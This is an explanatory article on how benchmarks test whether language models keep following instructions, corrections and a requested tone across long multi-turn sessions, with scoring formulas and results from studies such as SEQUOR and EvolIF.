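# Benchmarks for instruction following, lasting corrections and tone in multi-turn language model sessions

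## What does a session test measure that a single-question test cannot?

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of test prompts and a rule for scoring the replies. Most benchmarks for instruction following score the answer to a single question, then start a new conversation for the next. A session test runs a whole conversation and scores whether the model still obeys a rule from the opening message, whether it repeats a mistake the user has corrected, and whether its tone stays friendly through the last reply. Researchers have built at least half a dozen such tests since 2024, arguing that people use chat models this way. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, describes users building up a task over many turns, adding requirements in passing and revising earlier decisions.

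A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A session is one continuous conversation in which the model can draw on earlier turns. How the model uses those turns explains much of what can go wrong in a session.

### How a chat model receives a conversation

A chat model carries nothing over from one reply to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program resends the full history with each new message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement for the GPT models. Both companies also offer to store the history on their own servers, so the program sends only new messages. OpenAI still bills the earlier text as input each time, because the model has to process it again.

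This text often begins with a system message, which holds standing instructions from the developer, such as a house style. The system message must also reach the model at every reply. In one of OpenAI's interfaces, instructions in a particular top-level field apply only to the request that carries them, so they are missing from the next turn if the developer sends them only once. A test with this fault would record the model as disobeying a rule that was not in its input.

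The context is all the text a model can refer to while it writes a reply, including the reply itself. Developers measure its maximum length, the context window, in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for several of the company's 2026 models, enough for a very long conversation. It also warns that accuracy and recall degrade as text accumulates, so a rule can have less effect later in a session even if it is still inside the window. When the window fills up, some chat applications drop the oldest turns and others replace them with a summary, so a rule from turn 1 may no longer be in the context.

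A conversation does not change a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. A user who writes that a name should be "Dr Osei" has therefore not taught the model anything lasting. The message is added to the context, alongside the mistaken draft, and affects the next reply only if it is still in the context and the model gives it priority over the draft.

### A six-turn example

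Suppose a user wants help with an email to someone called Osei. The model's first draft opens with "Dear Mr Osei".

| Turn | What the user does | What the reply has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the email in bullet points and a warm tone | Bullets, warm tone |
| 2 | Corrects "Mr Osei" to "Dr Osei" | Bullets, warm tone, "Dr Osei" |
| 3 | Asks for a further draft | Bullets, warm tone, "Dr Osei" |
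| 4 | Tells the model to drop the bullets | No bullets, warm tone, "Dr Osei" |
| 5 | Asks for a further draft | No bullets, warm tone, "Dr Osei" |
| 6 | Asks for a further draft | No bullets, warm tone, "Dr Osei" |

In turn 1, the user asks for bullets and a warm tone. These are two constraints, or requirements on the form, style or content of replies. Turn 2 is a correction, in which the user rejects something in a reply and says what should be done instead. Turn 4 is a withdrawal, a message that cancels an earlier constraint. A constraint is active from the moment the user gives it until the user replaces or withdraws it. The withdrawal at turn 4 cancels only the request for bullets, so the request for warmth stays active to the end of the session.

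This reading of the user's wishes matches what at least one developer, OpenAI, intends. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires an assistant to try to follow all applicable instructions unless one conflicts with an instruction of higher authority. Between instructions of equal authority, explicit ones outrank implicit ones and later ones outrank earlier ones, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The turn 4 instruction about bullets therefore overrides the one in turn 1, while the turn 2 instruction about the name still applies.

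Given the six messages as separate tests, a capable model will write a warm email in bullets, change the title in a draft that says "Mr Osei", and rewrite a bulleted draft as paragraphs. The requests for further drafts are the easiest, since on their own they ask only for an email. The same model can pass all six tests and still fail the session by writing "Dear Mr Osei" again at turn 3 or going back to bullets at turn 5, even though each of those drafts would be a good answer to the message directly before it.

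This is hard partly because outdated material stays in the context. At turn 5, the context contains a request for bullets, three drafts in bullets, one draft without them, and a single instruction to drop them. The first draft also still contains the name "Mr Osei". The model has to work out from the order of events which parts still apply.

A full session is harder to get right partly because it contains more requirements. The six replies must meet 17 in total, two in the first and three in each of the others. If a model met each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the rest, it would get a single reply with three requirements fully right 86% of the time, but the entire session only 42% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because once "Mr Osei" reappears in one draft, the model has a recent wrong example to copy in the next.

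A model's first reply can overstate how well it follows instructions later in a session. *StateWise* (2026) ran 240 conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and counted how many active constraints each reply followed. The share fell from 88.7% at the first turn to 65.3% at the eighth. A single-question test would have measured only the first figure. The model is old and small, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems.

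### Instructions, corrections and tone

Single-question tests already measure instruction following, up to a point. A session test also measures persistence, the share of active constraints or corrections that later replies still satisfy. In one conversation from *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a user planning a children's film festival starts by ruling out any film with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. The last message asks for historical films that show diverse cultures and does not mention ratings, so the model has to apply the rule without a reminder.

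Corrections differ from other instructions because they depend on something the model has already written. A single-question test can supply a faulty draft and ask for a repair, but that only measures whether the model can make the repair. The user in the example wants to know whether the same repair will be needed again. Real corrections are often terse. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' messages to ChatGPT, includes "no i mean without using boolean" and a request to keep a whole essay while cutting about 300 words. The students did not say how long either correction should apply, but the first might well apply to all the code that follows, and the second probably applies to one draft only.

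*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) distinguishes users who supply the fix, users who only name the problem, and users who only say the reply is wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the fault in 90.9% of replies on average when the user named the problem, and in 84.9% when the user only said the reply was wrong. With no feedback the figure was 81.7%, so a bare complaint added only 3.2 percentage points. Only a message that supplies the fix is a correction in the sense used for turn 2, because the other two kinds give later replies nothing definite to follow.

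Tone is the manner of a reply, such as formal, warm, blunt or playful. A requested tone is also a constraint, but it is hard to score. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction with no clear standard for success. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise places tone among the instructions that no program can reliably check, and uses other language models to grade it.

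Tone also varies by degrees, unlike the name in the greeting, which is either right or wrong. An email can become slightly cooler with every draft until the last one is merely polite, without any one draft looking like a failure. This is an example of drift, an unrequested change in the model's behaviour over a session. A tester can find it only by comparing replies from different points in the same conversation.

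### IFEval and MT-Bench

Most of the later work draws on two benchmarks from 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. The second turn builds on the first. For example, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, graded each reply out of ten, and its own replies averaged 8.99.

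That left little room for improvement, and by early 2025 Sirdeshmukh and colleagues described leading models as close to perfect on MT-Bench. The more basic limit is that MT-Bench conversations have only two turns. On the Osei email, a two-turn test would end with the reply that changes "Mr" to "Dr". It would not reach turn 3, where the model first has to keep the correction without a reminder. The grade is also a single number that mixes accuracy, relevance and creativity, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledged, so a low mark does not show whether the model failed on an instruction, a correction or the tone.

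Zhou and colleagues limited their benchmark, IFEval, to instructions that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. It has 541 single prompts, each with one or more instructions drawn from 25 types. GPT-4 satisfied every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts. IFEval covers less as a result of this limit, but it costs little to run, and two people who score the same replies with it get the same result, which isn't guaranteed with human or model graders.

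By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, some of them with as few as two billion weights, according to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). The same paper introduced IFBench, a successor with 58 new types of constraint, on which strong models of the time such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types, becoming good at those particular instructions without becoming equally good at instructions in general. One version of IFBench includes a conversation in which the user asks for something, receives an answer and then asks for a rewrite under a constraint. The conversation ends with that rewrite, so IFBench, like IFEval, cannot measure whether a model keeps following an instruction in later turns.

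*LIFT* (2026) points out that neither IFEval nor IFBench scores whether the reply did the job the user wanted. A page of bullet points addressed to Dr Osei could pass without containing a usable message. An experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues suggests that this concern is justified. When they trained a model with rewards for satisfying checkable constraints, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

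Models score much lower on session tests than on IFEval. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on a model for in-house corporate use, gives scores of 78.7% on IFEval and 37.4% on MultiChallenge for the same model. The difference can't be attributed to conversation alone, because MultiChallenge also tests skills other than instruction following. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also kept a MultiChallenge conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed it, which deliberately lowers scores.

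The low scores that Xu and colleagues report may partly reflect the difficulty of the constraints rather than the effect of the session. Frontier models are nearly perfect on IFEval, but the best of the 14 models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in only 48.4% of conversations with program-checked constraints. Those constraints came from IFBench's harder set, and the average pass rate was only 33.4% even in conversations with a single constraint. With three constraints it was 12.5%. Conversation length made no detectable difference between four and ten turns, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) used 50-turn conversations and did find a decline, of more than 11% in some cases, even when the model had just one constraint to follow. To separate the effect of the session from the difficulty of the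 constraint, a test has to score the same constraint both early and late.

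## How is a test conversation built and scored?

To turn the Osei conversation into a test, a researcher has to decide who writes the user's messages, who writes the model's earlier replies and which replies to score. Published benchmarks build test conversations in four main ways.

| Construction | Who writes the user's messages | Who writes the earlier replies | What the tester scores |
|---|---|---|---|
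| Fixed history | The tester, in advance | The tester or another model, in advance | The final reply |
| Fixed user messages | The tester, in advance | The tested model | Any or all replies |
| Simulated user | A language model, during the test | The tested model | Any or all replies |
| Probe on a copied session | The user in the copied session | The model in the copied session | The answer to an added question |

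### Fixed history with one graded reply

The method that takes the least work is to give the model a prewritten conversation and ask for the next reply. For the Osei email, a tester would write the first five turns in advance, drafts included, and score only the draft at turn 6. Every model gets the same text, so differences in the earlier conversation cannot affect the scores. Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF this way, with earlier replies written by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. To filter out impossible tasks, they kept a task only if at least one of up to eight attempts at the final reply met every constraint.

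The drawback is that the tested model inherits someone else's work. If the prewritten drafts all say "Dr Osei", it has good examples to copy and never has to deal with a mistake of its own. *Hy-MultiTurn* measured this effect by running 17 models on three kinds of task, first with their own earlier replies and then with GPT-5.5's. Averaged over the three kinds, the score rose from 54.0% to 61.5%. (The paper prints 68.0% for the second average, which does not follow from its own figures for the three kinds.)

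GPT-5.5's replies helped for different reasons in different tasks. Where the user kept revising prices, dates or room assignments, scores rose from 61.3% to 75.4% with GPT-5.5's replies, and to 75.1% when the researchers removed the earlier replies. The models' own replies had lowered scores by repeating outdated values. Other tasks depended on something the user had mentioned in passing, such as owning a cat. In these tasks, GPT-5.5's replies raised the score from 44.3% to 53.4%, but removing the earlier replies lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-5.5 had turned the passing remark into an explicit condition, which the tested model could find more easily.

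A history taken from another model can also make a model look worse. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) swapped conversations between models in scenarios that one had passed and the other had failed. When the failing model received the passing model's conversation up to the final message, its failure became a pass in 62.5% of cases. In the reverse swap, 60.4% of passes became failures. No result changed when models received their own earlier conversations back.

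A score from a fixed history therefore depends partly on who wrote the history. In ComplexIF, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies for all the tasks that judges grade and also came first on those tasks. It may be the best of the 14 models at them, but continuing from its own replies and the filter for solvable tasks could both have helped it.

### Fixed user messages with live replies

A tester can instead write only the user's six messages and let the model produce all six replies. Each model then has to work with its own drafts, and the tester can score every turn. SEQUOR builds its 50-turn conversations this way.

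Scripted user messages are written in advance, so they may not fit the model's replies. The message at turn 2 of the Osei conversation corrects "Mr" to "Dr", which makes no sense if the first draft already said "Dr Osei". *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives shorter examples, such as "yes" and "that one", which become incoherent if the model asks a different question from the scripted one. Canaverde and colleagues reduce this risk in SEQUOR by having the user ask a series of open-ended questions. That works for lasting instructions but not for corrections, which only make sense if the model has made the mistake being corrected.

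A script can also come from an earlier conversation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes running a conversation with a simulated user, then replaying the same user messages while changing the model's replies. Because the user messages stay the same, any change in the result must come from the model's earlier replies. The method doesn't capture how a real user would have responded to the changed replies.

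Recorded user messages also depend on the model that first received them, because users ask different questions after a good answer than after a bad one. When Chen and colleagues replayed the user messages from a passing model's conversation to a model that had failed, 45.8% of the failures became passes, even though the second model wrote all its own replies. When they replayed messages from a failing model's conversation to a model that had passed, 54.2% of the passes became failures. Replaying messages from a model's own earlier conversation changed only 3.6% of results.

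### A simulated user who reacts

A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's messages during the test. It suits tests of corrections because it can check the draft for "Mr Osei" and object only if the mistake is there. RefuteBench 2.0 uses one to reject a model's answers. However, two models may receive different messages, and any mistake by the simulator affects the score.

Chen and colleagues found that when the simulated user was free to choose its next action, it often ended the conversation early or let side issues displace the final test. In their design, a language model reads the latest reply, fixed rules determine the user's next action (such as correcting the reply or adding a constraint), and a language model then writes the user's message. On 100 scenarios, replacing the model behind the simulated user changed each tested model's pass rate by at most 4%.

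Simulators can agree with each other and still behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which the model works as a customer service agent. The simulated users were too cooperative and too similar in style, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Models succeeded more often with simulated users than with people.

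*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also used τ-bench and found that simulated users made models look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Neither study tested writing tasks like the Osei email, but excessive cooperation would matter there too, because a simulated user who accepts "Mr Osei" never makes the correction.

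Chen and colleagues also compared several constructions on the same 200 cases, scoring only the final reply each time.

| Construction | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed history | 32.5% |
| Replayed user messages | 35.0% |
| Simulated user | 36.5% |
| Messages filled in from templates | 43.5% |

The first three differ by at most eight cases out of 200, so there is only weak evidence that the choice between them changes the average. The templates made the test easier, probably because they state every requirement plainly and at the planned moment. Many results for individual models can still change when the averages are similar, as happened when histories were exchanged.

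### Probes on a copied session

A probe is a test question that the tester puts to a copy of the session. Because a chat model is stateless, copying a session only means sending the same text again with a different last message. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a 1,242-turn coding session at 12 points, each time adding a question, recording the answer and discarding the copy. If they had asked the questions in the session itself, the questions and answers would have stayed in the context and could have influenced later work and later probes.

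The questions had nothing to do with the task. One asked for the model's favourite programming language, to see whether it still spoke like a standard assistant. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3, with 3 for a fully assistant-like reply. Ding and colleagues then asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and the same pattern of turns. Their measure of drift is the difference between the two averages:

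drift gap = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session

The filler separates the effect of the session's content from that of its length. It does not show which content matters, and text from unrelated sessions shifted the answers by a similar amount.

Probes don't change the original conversation, and a tester can ask many of them at the same point. However, a model's answer to a side question may not match what it does in its work. A probe after turn 5 might ask for Osei's title and get "Dr", even though the draft above says "Mr". Probes can also have the weakness of a fixed history, which is that the model may be answering after replies it didn't write. This was true of most of the 23 models that Ding and colleagues compared on a session recorded with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

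### Scoring the Osei session

Suppose that a model handles the first four turns of the Osei conversation correctly. Its draft at turn 5 then says "Mr Osei", and its draft at turn 6 says "Dr Osei" but brings back the bullets. The scores below need four counts for each turn *t*:

- aₜ is the number of active constraints, including corrections and anything the user has just asked for.
- sₜ is the number of those that the reply satisfies.
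- wₜ is the number of constraints that the user has withdrawn by then.
- rₜ is the number of withdrawn constraints that the reply still follows.

| Turn | Active constraints | aₜ | sₜ | wₜ | rₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bullets, warm tone | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Bullets, warm tone, "Dr Osei" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Bullets, warm tone, "Dr Osei" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Warm tone, "Dr Osei" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
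| 5 | Warm tone, "Dr Osei" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Warm tone, "Dr Osei" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 14 | 13 | 3 | 1 |

The 14 active constraints and the three checks for unwanted bullets give the full session 17 requirements. The scores are as follows, where N is the number of turns.

| Measure | Formula | Osei session |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled persistence | Σsₜ / Σaₜ | 13/14 = 92.9% |
| Turn-averaged persistence | (1/N) × Σ(sₜ / aₜ) | 5.5/6 = 91.7% |
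| Success over turns | (number of turns with sₜ = aₜ) / N | 5/6 = 83.3% |
| Relapse | Σrₜ / Σwₜ | 1/3 = 33.3% |
| Session success | 1 if sₜ = aₜ and rₜ = 0 at every turn, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Per-turn accuracy needs more than one session. For a test with D sessions, it is

accuracy at turn t = (number of sessions with sₜ = aₜ at that turn) / D

A tester can plot this figure for each turn to see whether replies get worse as sessions go on, which the single scores in the table cannot show.

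The two versions of persistence differ because pooling gives more weight to turns with more constraints. The one broken constraint is 1 of 14 checks in the pooled score but half of turn 5's score in the averaged one. Both versions count the first reply that has to satisfy a constraint. A stricter tester could count only later replies, which leaves 11 checks and a persistence of 10/11, or 90.9%.

How the tester treats the withdrawal matters more. The draft at turn 6 uses bullets again, which would annoy the user, but it counts as a success over turns because a withdrawn constraint is no longer active. If the tester treated "no bullets" as a new constraint, persistence would fall to 15/17 and success over turns to 4/6. As defined here, persistence does not measure whether the model respects withdrawals, so a benchmark has to report relapse separately. Raw relapse is also flawed because it includes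 bullets that the model would have used without ever being asked for them.

Session success is the harshest measure. If a model has a 98% chance of getting each turn right, independently of the others, its chance of getting all 50 turns of a session right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A model that rarely makes mistakes can therefore still have a low rate of session success in a long test.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SysBench*, scored five-turn conversations at several levels, using models that are now old. GPT-4o satisfied 87.1% of constraints and got 76.4% of replies fully right. Their figures for two kinds of conversation imply that it got all five replies right in about 32% of sessions. If failures were independent across turns, that share would be about 26%. The higher figure suggests that failures are concentrated in some sessions.

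Qin and colleagues also measured the share of a session that the model completes before its first failure, averaged over sessions. GPT-4o scored 54.4%. The Osei session would score 4/6, because the model first breaks a constraint at turn 5. If the first failure came at turn 2, the score would be 1/6, whereas session success would be zero in both cases.

The same choice between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring arises within one reply. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, where a task can have more than a hundred separate requirements, GPT-5.5 scored 77.2% with partial credit and 41.1% when a reply had to meet every requirement. Partial credit is more useful for finding out what went wrong, but the stricter score is closer to what matters to someone who wants to send an email the model wrote without checking it.

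### EvolIF

Most session tests stop after a set number of turns. EvolIF, the benchmark introduced in *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025), continues the session until the model has failed several times in a row. Better models therefore get longer conversations, which is meant to keep the test from becoming too easy as models improve.

A program tracks what the user wants in three layers. The top layer is the topic, and at each turn the user can continue with it, start a new one or return to an old one. The middle layer is the set of constraints for each topic, and the program can add or remove constraints. The bottom layer is the detail of each constraint, so a limit of 80 words can become 120. In a conversation like Osei's, the user might set a word limit for the email, spend two turns on a holiday plan, and then return to the email with a new limit. The model would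 have to recover the email's other constraints without a reminder.

The constraints fall into 12 groups, including length, punctuation, required words and emotion. A topic can have only one constraint from each group at a time, which prevents contradictions such as all capitals and all lowercase. A language model writes each message from the tracked state, using one of 500 styles. Automatic checks test whether the message conveys the right topic and constraints, and people review any that keep failing. 1.26% of messages failed the check on constraints, and most of those failures were false alarms.

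EvolIF therefore has an exact record of which constraints are active at every turn, which a freely improvising simulator would not provide. But the simulated user reacts to bad replies only by ending the conversation. It never complains, and its next message asks for the same things whether the last reply was right or wrong.

The decision to leave depends on a patience score, which starts at 3. Each reply that breaks any active constraint lowers it by one, and a fully correct reply restores it to 3. The session ends when it reaches zero. A model that fails turns 5, 6 and 7 loses the user, but one that fails turns 5, 6 and 8 does not. (The equation printed in the paper has success and failure the wrong way round, but the text describes the rule correctly.)

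Jia and colleagues report several measures for these sessions:

- Endurance is the average length of a session in turns. They also count the fully successful turns and the longest unbroken run of them.
- Recovery is the share of failed turns, leaving out the last turn of the session, that a fully successful turn follows. They calculate it for each session and then average.
- Robustness is the share of fully successful turns in each session, averaged over sessions. With the symbols above, each session contributes (number of turns with sₜ = aₜ) / N.

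They tested ten models from 2025 on 150 conversations. The table gives the top three and the bottom two by robustness.

| Model | Turns per session | Fully successful turns | Longest run | Recovery | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 29.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 27.5% | 60.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 24.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 19.1% | 39.4% |
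| Mistral Large 3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 15.8% | 38.6% |

The best and worst models differ widely on every measure, but the stopping rule affects how to read the figures. A session that ends because the user runs out of patience always ends with three failures, so if it has N turns, its robustness is at most (N − 3)/N. Such a session cannot score above 70% if it lasts ten turns, and it scores zero if it lasts three. Robustness therefore partly duplicates session length. It also gives a short, bad session the same weight as a long, good one. Pooling all of GPT-5's turns gives a success rate of 72.9%, more than six points above its robustness.

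The rule also lowers recovery scores, because the last three failures include two missed chances to recover. A model that fails once, recovers immediately and much later fails three times in a row, ending the session, scores only one in three on recovery for that session. All ten models scored below 30%, and Jia and colleagues concluded that models generally lack resilience, but the low scores are partly due to the way sessions end.

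The length of the sessions is better evidence of repeated failure. GPT-5 failed about 27% of its turns. If those failures had been independent, three in a row would have taken about 68 turns on average, but its sessions lasted 19. One likely reason is that a constraint the model cannot satisfy stays active across turns. The hardest group of constraints required the model to use certain words an exact number of times. GPT-5 managed this 90.7% of the time and Grok 4 Fast only 9.3%. One such constraint can end a session within three turns even if the model remembers it, so a short session doesn't necessarily mean the model forgot.

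The gap between models also depends on how patient the user is. Jia and colleagues added up the share of constraints satisfied at each turn, with a perfect turn counting as one. GPT-5 led Llama 4 Maverick by 5.0 on this measure with a patience of 1, and by 11.9 with a patience of 3. A model that can recover gets more chances to do so with a patient user, but the benchmark provides no evidence of how patient real users are.

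### Checkers and judges

All these formulas require a way to tell whether a reply satisfies a constraint. A checker is a program that decides this, and a judge is a language model that does so. For the Osei email, a checker could search for "Dr Osei" and for lines that start with a bullet, but the warm tone would need a judge. EvolIF uses checkers for nine of its constraint groups and GPT-4.1 as a judge for the other three, which are emotion, style and the age of the intended reader.

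A checker like IFEval's needs few resources and gives repeatable results, but it can be consistently wrong. For example, a checker that fails any reply containing "Mr Osei" would reject a correct draft that begins by mentioning the change from "Mr Osei" to "Dr Osei". *Hy-MultiTurn* tested its checker on answers that deserved full marks, copies with deliberate errors, and replies it might unfairly fail. *Hy-MultiTurn* also dropped tasks in which the checker had trouble finding the relevant part of the reply.

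Judges can check many more kinds of constraint, including loosely worded ones, but their mistakes are harder to predict. They also disagree with one another, which matters when a benchmark ranks models. Testers try to limit these problems by asking narrow questions. Qin and colleagues gave their judge a handwritten checklist for each user message, and it agreed with people more than 94% of the time.

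Chen and colleagues combined the two methods by having a language model pick out the relevant evidence in the final reply and a program apply the rules for passing. The program always treats the same evidence the same way, but the result still depends on what the model picks out. In their audit, three different models in that role each agreed with people on 88% to 90% of cases.

### How SEQUOR's judge affects its scores

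Canaverde and colleagues tested four candidate judges for SEQUOR. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 write two answers to each pair, one that followed the constraint and one that broke it. They then asked each judge whether the answers complied. They chose GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which recognised 88.3% of the compliant answers and 98.8% of the violations. GLM-4.7 was slightly more accurate overall but cost more to run.

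These figures may understate the judge's accuracy, because the researchers checked only some of the answers by hand, and some of the supposedly compliant ones may have broken the constraint. But the researchers had already removed constraints on which judges often disagreed, so the same judge might do worse on a vaguer request, such as a warm tone.

Taken at face value, the figures mean that the judge wrongly fails about one compliant answer in nine. The effect grows with the number of constraints, because SEQUOR counts a turn as successful only if the judge finds that every constraint was met. A model that made no mistakes would score about 88% with one constraint and, if the judge's errors are independent, about 69% (0.883³) with three.

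This error lowers the scores, but it cannot produce a decline over turns by itself if the judge is equally accurate throughout and the number of constraints stays the same. Let p be the true share of replies that satisfy a single constraint at some turn. The judge accepts 88.3% of those replies and wrongly accepts 0.7% of the others, so

measured accuracy = 0.883p + 0.007(1 − p) = 0.007 + 0.876p

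If p is the same at turn 1 and turn 50, measured accuracy is the same too. If p falls from 100% to 80%, measured accuracy falls from 88.3% to 70.8%, so the judge's errors make the decline look slightly smaller than it is.

The argument fails if the user adds constraints along the way. A flawless model's score would drop from about 88% with one constraint to 78% with two and 69% with three, so part of any measured decline would come from the judge. The argument would also fail if the judge were less accurate on late replies than on early ones. Canaverde and colleagues validated their judge on answers to single questions, and that validation cannot rule this out. People could test it directly by grading a sample of replies from the first and last turns.

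## Do models keep following instructions as a conversation grows?

Most models follow an instruction less reliably late in a long session than at the start, but the size of the decline varies widely. When a user gave one constraint at the start of a 50-turn conversation and never changed it, accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points for one model and by 54.5 for another. These figures come from SEQUOR, which Canaverde and colleagues published in May 2026. SEQUOR scores every turn and introduces constraints in several ways, so it can separate some possible causes of the decline.

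### SEQUOR's constraints

To find constraints that real users had asked for, Canaverde and colleagues had a language model search a public collection of one million chatbot conversations from 2023 for every requirement on the form or style of a reply. After removing duplicates and unsafe requests, they tried each constraint on 100 tasks and applied three filters, with three language models as judges.

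- A constraint had to be satisfiable. Every judge had to find that it made sense for at least 70% of the tasks. A limit of 100 words passes this filter, but a demand for a Python function doesn't, because it only suits programming questions.
- It had to be non-trivial. Small models answered the tasks without seeing the constraint, and every judge had to find that at least 70% of the answers broke it. This removes requests such as "Answer in proper English", which models satisfy anyway.
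- It had to be objective. All the judges had to agree on whether the answer complied in at least 70% of the tasks. A request for a creative response is the paper's example of one that is too subjective.

This left 1,446 constraints. Some are plausible at work, such as a ban on pronouns or a reply in exactly two paragraphs, and others are playful, such as a reply in the style of a rap battle. The second filter probably makes SEQUOR harder than everyday use, because it keeps only rules that a model wouldn't follow by default. A model that returns to its default style will therefore fail. Instruction following would decline less for a user who asks for something the model tends to do anyway.

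The user's questions come from 200 invented people, each with 50 open-ended questions about their day. No question depends on an earlier answer. Canaverde and colleagues combined these questions with five ways of introducing constraints. Two of the five each have a 5-turn and a 10-turn version, which makes seven sets of 200 conversations, or 1,400 in total, each 50 turns long.

### SEQUOR's results

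Canaverde and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best overall. The table shows how many percentage points of per-turn accuracy the models lost between turn 1 and turn 50.

| Name in SEQUOR | What the user does | Average fall | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Gives one constraint at turn 1 | 26 | 10.5 |
| Tuples | Gives three constraints at turn 1 | 38 | 24.4 |
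| Replace | Replaces the constraint every 10 turns | 23 | 11.5 |
| Add | Gives one constraint at turn 1 and adds two more later | 63 | 40 (10-turn version) |
| Everything | Adds and replaces constraints at random, up to three at a time | 27 | 9 |

These falls are differences in percentage points, although the paper prints them with a per cent sign. Each accuracy figure is a share of 200 sessions, so it can only change in steps of half a point. Of the 55 falls the paper lists for individual models, 53 are exact multiples of half a point, which would be very unlikely if they were relative changes.

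The paper's abstract gives much smaller falls, of more than 11%, 40% and 9%. These are close to the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and are a poor guide to a typical model. Even Gemini ended below 60% accuracy when it had three constraints to follow. In the mixed condition, only Gemini and the largest Qwen3 model stayed above 70% throughout, and most of the others were below 60% by turn 50.

Larger models were not always better at following a single constraint as the conversation grew. Three Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters lost 12.5, 15 and 16 points, respectively. In the mixed condition, where the constraints kept changing, they lost 34, 27 and 13 points, so the largest model lost the least only in that condition. A model that starts with a low score has less room to fall, so a small drop does not necessarily mean a good score.

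When the user replaced a constraint, average accuracy returned to about its level at turn 1. Models can therefore still take up a new instruction late in a long conversation, but they don't follow it for as long. In the 10-turn version, the final replacement comes at turn 41, so most of the 23-point fall must happen in the last nine turns. With a single constraint, a similar fall took 49 turns. Canaverde and colleagues also noticed that accuracy often dropped faster after a replacement than after the first turn. The cause could be the longer context or the many earlier replies that follow constraints the user has since cancelled.

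### Length of the conversation

The single-constraint sessions show that a growing conversation can weaken instruction following even when the number of constraints stays the same. However, ComplexIF found no effect of length between four and ten turns. The two results may be compatible. If SEQUOR's 26-point fall were spread evenly over the session, it would be only about 3 points between turns 4 and 10, which a test could easily miss. The models in ComplexIF also continued from a prewritten history, whereas those in SEQUOR could copy their own earlier mistakes.

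Testing the same rule with and without a preceding conversation measures the conversation's effect more directly. *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) did this with a limit of five sentences per answer. In one version, a single message contained both the rule and a question that invited a long answer. In the other, the user gave the rule first, talked about unrelated topics for several turns, and then asked the same kind of question. GPT-5 wrote about 100 conversations for each version. All nine models did worse after a conversation. The table shows five of them.

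| Model | Rule and question in one message | Rule given earlier in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93% | 24% |

Accuracy depended less on the number of turns than on whether there was a conversation at all. Across the models, it was 40% in five-turn conversations, 15% at eight turns and 25% at eleven, with no steady trend. The paper also mentions a peak of 96% at ten turns, but that figure is from a different test, of choosing the right tool. Myung concluded that distractions and competing requests matter more than length. The experiment can't show which distractions matter, because the longer version separates the rule from the question, changes the topic and adds earlier replies all at once.

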